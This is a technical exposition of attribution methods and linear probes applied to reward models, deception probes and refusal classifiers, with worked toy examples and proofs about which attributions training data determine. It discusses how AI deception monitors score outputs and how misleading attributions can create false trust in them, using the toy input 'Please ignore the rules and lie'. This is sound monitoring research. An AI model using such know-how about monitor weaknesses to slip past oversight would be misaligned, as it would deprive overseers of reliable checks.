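# Attribution Methods and Probes on Reward Models, Deception Probes and Refusal Classifiers

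## The models, the attribution methods and the probes

Attribution methods explain a single numerical output of a neural network. They divide the credit for it among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, or among the network's internal components. Probes are small classifiers, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, the values its internal units take on a given input. Researchers developed both tools largely on image classifiers, which sort pictures into many classes (1,000 in the best-known case, the ImageNet photo collection).

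Researchers now use these methods on models with far smaller outputs. A reward model outputs one score per response, and a deception probe or refusal classifier outputs one of two labels. An important open question is whether methods from the many-class setting still identify the right causes in these models.

Reward models shape what language models learn to do. In the basic recipe described by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, fit a reward model to those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher rewards. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, calls the reward model the most safety-critical part of this process because the language model inherits whatever wrong preferences the reward model encodes. That may be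 a little strong, since developers now also train on tasks with checkable answers. But no program can check whether a reply is tactful, so training for qualities like tact still requires a learned score.

Monitors matter because their scores determine which outputs get flagged. If a deception monitor's score depends only on a few suspicious words, an attribution should show that. An attribution that hides it is worse than none, because it gives people a reason to trust the monitor.

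### Four kinds of output

An image classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each of $K$ classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

An attribution method explains a single number, called its target. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on image models, allows the target to be either the logit or the probability of the class in question. The two are not interchangeable, because the probability of "greyhound" also depends on the logits of all the other classes.

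A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. Where the original layer scored every token in the vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), the new one computes a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Nadaf writes it as $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the vector of activations at the final token, $w$ a vector of learned weights and $b$ a constant. People rarely supply such numbers directly. They say which of two responses they prefer, and the Bradley–Terry rule, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives as the common choice, connects those choices to the rewards:

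$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 2 means a preference probability of about 0.88, and a gap of 0 means a probability of 0.5. Training lowers the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over many pairs, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the loss unchanged, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, notes. *From Approximation to Emergence* also cautions that the score represents only whatever the annotators were responding to in the examples they saw.

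A linear probe takes an activation vector $h$ from somewhere inside another model and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the property is present, for instance that the model's statement is deceptive. Here too $w \cdot h + b$ is a logit. A softmax over two classes reduces to the same form, because $e^{z_1}/(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}) = \sigma(z_1 - z_2)$. The Bradley–Terry rule is then a two-class softmax in which the "classes" are two responses.

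Refusal can become a number in two ways. One is a separate classifier that takes a request or a reply and gives a verdict, again through a sigmoid. The other uses the language model itself and adds up the probability that its reply begins with any phrase on a fixed list $S$, such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry":

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = \sum_{s \in S} \prod_{t} P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

Each product multiplies the probabilities of a phrase's successive tokens. The measure takes little compute, but it is crude: it misses refusals in unusual words and counts "I'm sorry to hear that" as a refusal. It also applies a two-way classification to a model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so it is somewhere between the image classifier and the probe.

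### The attribution methods, on one sentence

Take a toy monitor that scores the sentence "Please ignore the rules and lie" for harmful intent. Each of the six words has a switch $x_i$, which is 1 when the word is present and 0 when someone deletes it. The monitor's first layer counts words of three kinds: $d$ for words that can make up a call to break rules (here "ignore" and "rules"), $l$ for words about lying ("lie") and $c$ for courtesies ("Please"). The score is

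$$z = -2 + \text{ReLU}(4d - 4) + 2l - c$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. One rule-breaking word on its own adds nothing, while two together add 4. The full sentence scores 3, a probability of harm of about 0.95. With every word deleted the score is −2. The target below is always the score $z$, which the general formulas write as $f(x)$, with $x$ now standing for the whole input.

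The **gradient** is the oldest and simplest method. It measures how fast the target changes when one input changes slightly:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For image models, the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes running the image through the network, computing the gradient of one class score with respect to each pixel, and drawing the result as a picture. In the toy monitor, "ignore" and "rules" each get 4, "lie" gets 2, "Please" gets −1, and the other two words get 0.

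**Gradient times input** multiplies each gradient by the value of its input, $\phi_i = x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. All the switches are at 1, so the products equal the gradients. In a real language model, each word enters as an embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers, and analysts sum the products over that vector to get one score per word.

These figures sum to 9, but the whole sentence raises the score by only 5, from −2 to 3, because the method has counted the joint effect of "ignore" and "rules" twice. A method is *complete* when its attributions always add up to the target at the input minus the target at a reference input, called the *baseline*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, notes that gradient times input is complete only for linear models.

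**Integrated gradients** repairs this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed moving in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and averaging the gradient along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the gradients along a path add up to the total change between its ends. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in output. When all six switches in the toy model move from 0 to 1 together, the ReLU stays at zero for the first half of the path. "Ignore" and "rules" have a gradient of 4 only in the second half, so each gets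 an attribution of 2. With 2 for "lie" and −1 for "Please", the attributions sum to 5.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Imagine adding the words one at a time in a random order and noting how much the score jumps as each arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average jump over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

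Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, $S$ is a subset without word $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are present. Whichever of "ignore" and "rules" is added second is credited with the full 4, so each gets 2 on average. Researchers were already using Shapley values to explain model predictions when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the version known as SHAP. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once $v$ is fixed, no other additive method satisfies all three conditions they consider desirable. One is a form of completeness. Another, consistency, requires that a word's attribution not fall when its contribution to every subset stays the same or rises. Six words have only 64 subsets, but each additional word doubles that number, so software uses a sample of the subsets.

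Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the toy sentence, but they can disagree in other cases. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, which sets the minimum, while Shapley values split it evenly between the two inputs. Sarpong and Commey conclude from cases like this that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

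**Removing one part at a time**, also known as occlusion or leave-one-out, needs no gradients. It compares the score with and without a word: $\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$. Deleting "ignore" takes the toy score from 3 to −1, so "ignore" gets 4. "Rules" also gets 4, and the sum is 9 again. A second weakness, shared with Shapley values, is that deleting words can leave text nobody would write, such as "Please ignore the and lie". A real network's score on such text may be weak evidence of how it handles normal text.

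**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each unit hands on what it receives to the units below it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. Nielsen and colleagues give the most common version of the rule:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j \theta_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} \theta_{j'k}} \, R_k$$

$R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ in the upper layer, $a_j$ the activation of unit $j$ below it, $\theta_{jk}$ the weight between them, and $\epsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero. Apart from what $\epsilon$ absorbs, the total relevance stays constant from layer to layer, so LRP divides up the score, which is 3 in the toy case, whereas integrated gradients divides up the difference of 5. "Ignore", "rules" and "lie" get 1.2 each and "Please" gets −0.6. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize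 LRP because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, and they present an example of such a pair. Sarpong and Commey say the standard rules avoid this for certain families of network, but because of the counterexample, the guarantee can't hold for every network.

**Grad-CAM** belongs to convolutional image networks, whose later layers consist of feature maps: grids that record how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the picture. It averages the gradient of the target over each map $A^k$ to get one weight per map, then adds the weighted maps together and discards negative values:

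$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_i}, \qquad L_i = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_i \Big)$$

The index $i$ runs over the $Z$ positions in the grid. We can treat the toy monitor's three kinds of word as three maps over six positions, with weights 4, 2 and −1. Grad-CAM then gives 4 to "ignore" and "rules" and 2 to "lie". "Please" counts against harm, so the final ReLU sets its score to zero. Leaving out negative evidence matters little when the input is a picture of a dog, but a verdict with only two sides depends as much on the evidence against it as on the evidence for it.

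| Method | Please | ignore | the | rules | and | lie | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient times input | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley values | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Removing one word | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| LRP | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

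*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines **activation patching** as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. It takes three runs, one on each of two prompts and a third that repeats one of them with an activation saved from the other (*PatchLens*, 2026). For example, the second prompt could be "Please explain the rules and lie", which scores −1 and gives the ReLU unit a value of 0. Copying that 0 into the run on the original sentence lowers the score from 3 to −1, so this unit accounts for the entire difference in score between the two sentences. Copying the count of words about lying changes nothing, because both sentences contain "lie". Patching traces only what differs between the prompts, so the result depends on which prompts are chosen.

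Copying from the harmless run into the flagged one shows whether a component is necessary for the high score, and copying the other way shows whether it is sufficient. The harmless sentence "Please explain the plan and lie" contains neither rule-breaking word. Copying the first layer's value for either "ignore" or "rules" into its run leaves the score at −1, because neither word raises the score alone, but copying the harmless value over either word in the flagged sentence lowers the score. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the pattern reverses when either of two components would be enough alone. They generally prefer patching to ablation, which sets an activation to zero and so removes everything it carries.

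Nadaf points out that reward models suit patching because every preference pair already supplies two prompts to compare. The reward can also be attributed directly to components. The final activation vector is the sum of what each layer adds to it, so the reward splits exactly into one term per component, $w \cdot h_c$ for component $c$, plus the constant. But a component also affects the reward through later layers that take its output as input, and $w \cdot h_c$ leaves out these indirect effects. Patching can therefore serve as an intervention test of whether the reward changes as the attribution predicts.

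Most of these methods also allow contrastive attribution, in which the target is a difference, such as the logit of "greyhound" minus that of "wolf", or the reward of one response minus that of another.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Linear probes began as a way to examine the layers of image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate classifier, $\text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$, on the activations $h_k$ of each layer $k$ to predict the image's class. They prevented the probes from influencing the network and compared them to thermometers placed at many points.

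Processing never adds information about the input, so everything a late layer holds about a lion in a photograph was, strictly speaking, already in the pixels. Processing changes how easy that information is to use. A printout of the image file as raw code contains the lion too, but a person would recognize it much more easily in the picture. A linear probe measures whether a property is in a form that a weighted sum can pick up, but it does not establish that the network uses the property.

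Alain and Bengio remarked that a probe can test for any factor that has labels, not only the network's own classes. A deception probe does this using the two-class case of their formula. They also warned that a layer may have far more activations than there are labelled examples, in which case a probe can fit even random labels and its readings are meaningless. This warning applies to deception probes too.

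Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of input $j$ is $w_j (h_j - E[h_j])$, the weight times the input's distance from its average. A probe is linear, but its inputs are activations, which are rarely independent and seldom mean anything to a reader individually. Attributing the probe's output to words requires tracing it back through the whole language model underneath.

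A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to replace activations with more readable units. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few directions out of a large stock. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with $h$ for the activations and ReLU as the nonlinear step:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

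Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. *Position* (2025) describes two ways to keep them at zero, either by penalizing the size of the entries or by retaining only the $K$ largest. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strong.

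Because the reward is linear in $h$, replacing $h$ with the autoencoder's reconstruction gives $r \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$, so feature $i$ contributes $f_i \,(w \cdot d_i)$ to the score. The same algebra applies to a probe's logit. The formula is approximate because it omits whatever the autoencoder fails to capture.

### Baselines, saturation and degenerate explanations

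A baseline is supposed to represent an empty input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for pictures and an all-zero embedding for text, and they advise checking that the network's output for the baseline is near zero. They admit that the zero embedding is not a valid text, but defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Sarpong and Commey list other choices, including the average input, random training examples, a blurred picture and a paraphrase of the sentence. A picture with no object in it is a fairly natural baseline for an object classifier, but it is much less clear what an empty response to a prompt would be, or what reward it should get.

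Saturation means that the output barely changes when the input does, so gradients are close to zero even though the input matters. Researchers working on image networks worried about this early on, and it was one motive for methods that use a baseline. Saturation can be expected in a confident monitor because a sigmoid flattens out near 0 and 1.

A degenerate explanation looks valid, or passes a test, but carries no information about what the model relies on. The classic case is guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that also discards negative signals on the way back. It draws crisp outlines of the objects in an image. Sarpong and Commey report that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values, the method still produced visually similar pictures. *Saliency Maps* likens such methods to edge detectors, which trace the outlines in a photograph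 without any trained model.

Three questions follow for models with one or two outputs. Does saturation hide the inputs that matter when the target is a reward or a probe's output, and does it help to explain the logit instead of the probability? Is there a baseline that represents the absence of a signal for a score with no natural zero, and do different reasonable baselines lead to the same explanation? Does having so few outputs make degenerate explanations easier to produce or harder to detect, since a two-class output has no third class to check an explanation against?

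## Mathematical analysis: which attributions the training data fix

Training compares a network's outputs with labels or people's choices. Two networks can agree on everything that training compares and still compute different internal scores. If an attribution method explains them differently, the difference can't come from the data. Softmax classifiers and reward models both have this problem, in different places, and a short calculation shows where. A monitor with a single logit mostly doesn't have it.

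### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to all $K$ of them:

$$\frac{e^{z_c + g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{z_c}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_c$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities and the training loss unchanged. But it changes the gradient of each logit from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own. They add that a large share of the work on explaining image classifiers relies on it.

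Suppose that, for one patch of a photograph, the gradients of the logits for "greyhound", "wolf" and "cat" are 3, 1 and −1. Adding the same function $g$, whose gradient at that patch is 5, to every logit changes these gradients to 8, 6 and 4. The patch now appears to be strong evidence for "cat" instead of evidence against it, although the classifier's predictions are unchanged for every picture.

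Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made this change to a copy of VGG19 trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM heatmaps for the altered network's logits then highlighted the top-left corner of the picture, whether the class was "soccer ball" or "maze". Heatmaps computed from the probabilities didn't change. Further training would not repair the network, because the loss does not depend on the added term. Lerma and Lucas think ordinary training might produce something similar by accident, but they give no example.

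The same freedom exists in the weights of the last layer. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, study class activation maps, a family of heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM. The map for class $k$ is a weighted sum of feature maps, $M_k = \sum_i w_{i,k} F_i$. Adding the same constant $\Delta$ to feature map $i$'s weight for every class does not change the probabilities, but it changes the heatmap to $M_k + \Delta F_i$, which is brighter wherever $F_i$ is active. Subtracting a large enough constant causes what Oh and Noh call sign collapse, in which positive weights become negative and evidence for the class looks like evidence against it.

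Their remedy is to copy the last layer, train the copy as $K$ separate yes-or-no classifiers with a sigmoid each, and draw the heatmaps from the copy. They masked each picture with its heatmap and measured how far the class score fell. For Grad-CAM on a VGG-16 network that recognizes car models, the average fall improved from 56% to 10%, but for the original class activation maps on the same network and cars, it worsened from 31% to 44%. Another problem is that these heatmaps explain the copy, while the old softmax layer still makes the decision.

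Even though logit gradients could be anything, in ordinary networks they often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation that treats $e^{z_c}$ as proportional to how often the picture $x$ occurs with the label $c$. The gradient of $z_c$ then points towards pictures more typical of class $c$. Adding $g$ multiplies the implied frequency of each picture by $e^{g(x)}$ without changing how the classifier labels it. The labels therefore don't determine the network's implicit model of which pictures are common, but networks may happen to learn a decent one.

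To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with an extra objective that improves the implied model of the pictures. The gradients of these networks were better at identifying pixels that hardly matter. Even for an ordinary network, they identified such pixels better than that network's own gradients did. An objective with the opposite aim made the gradients less useful. So a clean-looking map for "greyhound" may reflect what greyhound pictures look like, which is not quite what the network uses to tell greyhounds from wolves.

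### The prompt-dependent shift in reward models

A reward model has one output, so there are no other logits to shift along with it. Its freedom comes from the way people supply the training data. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and a bonus that depends only on the prompt raises both rewards equally. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the Bradley–Terry model as underdetermined for this reason. For any function $c(x)$ of the prompt, the reward

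$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

fits the preferences exactly as well as $r$ does, because $c(x)$ cancels in $r'(x, y_1) - r'(x, y_2)$. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

For example, let $a$ be 1 if the response answers the question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be 1 if the prompt contains the word "please" and 0 if it doesn't. We compare the rewards $r = 2a + b$ and $r' = r + 5b = 2a + 6b$ on a prompt that contains "please" and has one correct and one incorrect response. The attributions below are for the correct response, with a baseline of $a = b = 0$.

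| | $r = 2a + b$ | $r' = 2a + 6b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the correct response | 3 | 8 |
| Reward of the incorrect response | 1 | 6 |
| Gap | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of preferring the correct response | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Attribution to the correct answer ($a$) | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution to "please" in the prompt ($b$) | 1 | 6 |

Both functions are linear, so the gradient, integrated gradients, Shapley values and removal all give these attributions. The first column attributes most of the reward to the correct answer, while the second attributes three quarters of it to a polite prompt. More preference data would not help to choose between the functions, since both predict the same preference for every pair.

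The prompt can still affect preferences between responses, and the data do determine that effect. Suppose the reward contains another term, $3ab$. The gap between the two responses is then 5 when the prompt says "please" and 2 when it doesn't, and a large enough set of comparisons would reveal the difference. A more natural case is a request for a short answer, which should raise the reward of short responses relative to long ones. The comparisons don't determine the part of a prompt word's effect that is the same for every response.

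In practice, some words in the response have the same problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that the shift can also depend on whatever the responses to a prompt have in common. If every sampled answer to a question about Paris mentions Paris, a bonus for the word "Paris" cancels in every comparison of those answers. When a dataset has only two responses per prompt, the two can easily share many such features.

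Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, developed a general theory of which reward functions remain possible after an unlimited amount of data of a given kind. In their setting, an agent moves through a series of states and collects rewards, and people compare whole trajectories. Noisy comparisons fix the total reward of each trajectory up to one constant, which is the same for all starting states. The constant is shared because the theorem assumes that people also compare trajectories with different starting states. In a language model, the starting state is the prompt, so if annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own constant.

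If annotators make more mistakes when two options are close, we can infer the size of the gap from how often they make mistakes. Without any mistakes, we could infer only the order, which would be the same if the reward were ten times as large. The attribution of 2 to the correct answer is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry rule.

Splitting a reward among the tokens of a response introduces further freedom. *From r to Q* (2024) analyses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preferences and treats it as an implicit reward model. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the text so far that is zero once the response is complete. Adding the change in $\Phi$ at each token to that token's reward changes the total reward only by $-\Phi$ at the end of the prompt, which is the same for every response to that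 prompt. Preferences between whole responses therefore can't determine how to divide the reward among tokens. The paper identifies $\Phi$ with the free term in the language model's logits, which is the $g$ of the image classifier, so the two kinds of freedom are the same in a DPO model.

### What removes the shift

The simplest fix is to attribute the difference between two rewards, $r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$, instead of a single reward, because the shift cancels in the difference. In the example, the attributions are then 2 for the correct answer and 0 for "please" under both reward functions. The preference pairs that Nadaf recommends for patching are suitable for computing these differences.

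Absolute labels also remove the shift. Some developers ask people to rate each response on a scale and train the model to predict the ratings, and a model that adds 5 points to every response to a polite prompt then gets those ratings wrong. For a group of $n$ responses to one prompt, with errors $e_j$ (reward minus rating), Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the average squared error into two parts:

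$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

Here $\bar e$ is the average error, $\bar r$ the average reward and $\bar h$ the average rating. A shift $c(x)$ changes only the last term. Otherwise identical models were trained with and without that term on four rated responses to each of 5,239 prompts. Each model then selected the best 30% of a pool of responses to many different prompts. For the larger of two model sizes, the term raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But the model without the term was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct compared with 75.3%. Common tests of reward models measure only that kind of ranking, so they would miss the improvement in the selected responses.

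Developers can also add a penalty during training. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine the scores of several reward models, which makes little sense if each has its own shifts, and so they penalized

$$\eta\,\big(r(x, y_1) + r(x, y_2)\big)^2$$

with a small $\eta$. This pushes the two rewards in each pair towards opposite values. In the example they become 1 and −1 whether or not the prompt says "please", and the attribution to "please" drops to 0. That zero is a convention, though. The developers chose it, and the annotators' preferences are just as compatible with 1 or 6. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, also settles the matter by convention, with a normalization that selects one reward function from each set of equivalent ones.

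Two reward models can still disagree after the shift is removed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 models for each task and size, using the same data but different random seeds. Accuracy on familiar data varied little, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both preference tasks. A shift can't cause this disagreement, because it doesn't change the ranking of responses to the same prompt. Attributions of reward differences may therefore vary between models that look equally good on the usual tests.

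### Does the shift matter if the network really computes it?

One reply is that an attribution describes a network, regardless of what the training data leave undetermined. The function $r'$ gives 6 points for "please", and deleting the word lowers the score by 6, so an attribution of 6 is correct.

The reply is right whenever someone uses the raw score. According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, a shift doesn't affect which of several responses to one prompt scores best, but it changes which responses pass a single threshold for all prompts, or survive when a developer filters a large dataset. Differences between prompts are also large in real reward models. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses, they accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six models' scores, but essentially none of the variation in human ratings. Part of the variation between prompts comes from the responses, since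 much of it remained after the same instruction replaced every prompt. Some of it is also informative. On the older HelpSteer set, where human ratings do differ between prompts, subtracting each prompt's average score made all six models select less helpful responses, by 0.07 to 0.33 points out of 4.

The reply fails when someone uses the attribution to explain why the model prefers one response to another, or to show what annotators valued. Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity in a reward function harmless if every function compatible with the data gives the same result in the intended use. Training a language model meets this criterion because rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal model, as *Direct Preference Optimization* shows. Explaining a preference by attributing a single reward to prompt words does not, since the same data allow attributions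 of both 1 and 6. The attribution target should therefore match the use, with the raw score for a global threshold and the reward difference for a preference.

### Why a single logit is better determined

For a monitor with one logit, $p = \sigma(z)$, and the formula runs backwards too:

$$z = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

If two monitors with a single sigmoid output give the same probability on every input, they also have the same logit and therefore the same input gradients. Adding a nonzero $g(x)$ to the logit would change the probability. If a developer instead builds the monitor with two logits and a softmax, adding the same $g(x)$ to both leaves the probability unchanged, but the difference $z_1 - z_2$ is still fixed.

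This contrast also appears in much simpler models. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) studies models that add up one curve per input, such as a curve for the effect of age on the risk of dying from pneumonia. With two outcomes, the curve rises exactly where the predicted risk rises. With three, the paper plots six models that make identical predictions even though their curves look completely different, all rising in one model and all falling in another. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) likewise describes such models as easy to read with two outcomes but still a challenge with more.

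The confusion can affect real decisions. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on US birth records with 12 outcomes: survival, ten specific causes of death and a group for all other causes. The usual display sets the curve for survival to zero, which removes the arbitrary $g$. In that display, the risk of every cause of death appeared to fall as birthweight rose, and a medical expert wondered why the causes did not differ more. They then transformed the curves so that each followed the probability of its own outcome, without changing any prediction. In the new curves, the risk of accidental death was lower for the smallest babies. Comparing a class with one reference class is a legitimate contrastive attribution, but it shows what makes that class more likely only when there are just two classes.

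This advantage of a single logit holds only if two monitors agree exactly. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a very fast ripple of height $\epsilon$ to a loss changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its gradients enormously, and the same is true of a logit. Removing a word is safer, because the ripple can change the result by at most $2\epsilon$. The labels may also fail to determine the monitor, as when a probe has more input activations than training examples. Measuring refusal by the first words of a language model's reply brings back the original problem, because token probabilities come from a softmax, and the training data fix the probability of "I" or "Sorry" but not its logit.

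### With two classes, one map is the negative of the other

The logarithm of a class probability is a target that the shift can't affect. Since $\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, differentiating gives

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \frac{\sum_k e^{z_k} \nabla z_k}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

The gradient of a class's log probability is its logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients of all classes. Adding $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient also adds $\nabla g$ to the average, so the difference stays the same. In the photograph with logit gradients 3, 1 and −1, let the probabilities of "greyhound", "wolf" and "cat" be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 1.6, and the gradients of the log probabilities are 1.4, −0.6 and −2.6. Adding 5 to each logit gradient gives 8, 6 and 4, but the gradients of the log probabilities don't change.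 The patch raises the logit for "wolf" but makes "wolf" less likely, because it raises the logit for "greyhound" more.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favor probabilities as targets for this reason, especially for integrated gradients. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish when a probability is close to 1.

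With $K = 2$ the weights are $p_c$ and $1 - p_c$, and the formula becomes

$$\nabla \log p_c = (1 - p_c)(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_{\text{other}})$$

The gradient for the other class is $-p_c(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_{\text{other}})$. The two maps are identical except for sign and overall strength. If the target is the probability itself, the strength is also equal, because $p_{\text{other}} = 1 - p_c$. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and removal then give exact opposites as well.

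Researchers who work with image classifiers often check a method by comparing its maps for different classes, because a method that highlights the same pixels for "greyhound" and "wolf" can't be showing what separates them. This check would have exposed the altered VGG19, whose heatmap for a logit stayed in the corner whatever the class. The check therefore doesn't work when there are two classes and the target is a probability, since signed maps are then always opposites and maps of absolute values are always the same. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so its maps for the two classes highlight regions that never overlap. This looks like excellent discrimination, but it would happen with any network, even an untrained one. Comparing the maps of two raw logits can still reveal a large shared term, but subtracting that term again leaves one map and its negative.

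The check requires a second class, which a reward model or a one-logit monitor doesn't have. Explaining $-z$ instead of $z$ only reverses the signs. To test whether a map depends on what such a model has learned, one has to change something else, such as the model's weights or the input.

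## Mathematical analysis: saturated outputs and the choice of baseline

For a monitor with one logit, the logit and the probability are both well-defined attribution targets. Their attributions can differ greatly because a confident monitor operates in the flat part of the sigmoid. For a reward, the choice of baseline can also determine whether the attributions sum to a positive or negative number.

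### Two redundant signs of deception

Suppose a monitor checks an AI's answer for two signs of deception. Sign $a$ is 1 if the answer contradicts the AI's own notes, and sign $b$ is 1 if it cites a source that doesn't exist. The logit is

$$z = 8a + 8b - 4$$

With neither sign, the logit is −4 and the probability of deception is 0.018. One sign raises them to 4 and 0.982, and both signs raise them to 12 and 0.999994. At a logit of 12, the slope of the sigmoid, $p(1-p)$, is only about 0.000006. When both signs are present, each of them gets these attributions:

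| Method | Target: probability | Target: logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00005 | 8 |
| Removing one sign | 0.018 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.49 | 8 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 0.49 | 8 |

All four methods give the same attributions for the logit because it is linear in the signs. For the probability, the largest attribution is about 10,000 times the smallest.

The attribution of 0.018 correctly shows that the monitor's confidence hardly depends on this sign, since the other sign is enough. But removing both signs lowers the probability by 0.98, so it would be wrong to conclude from two tiny attributions that the monitor ignores both.

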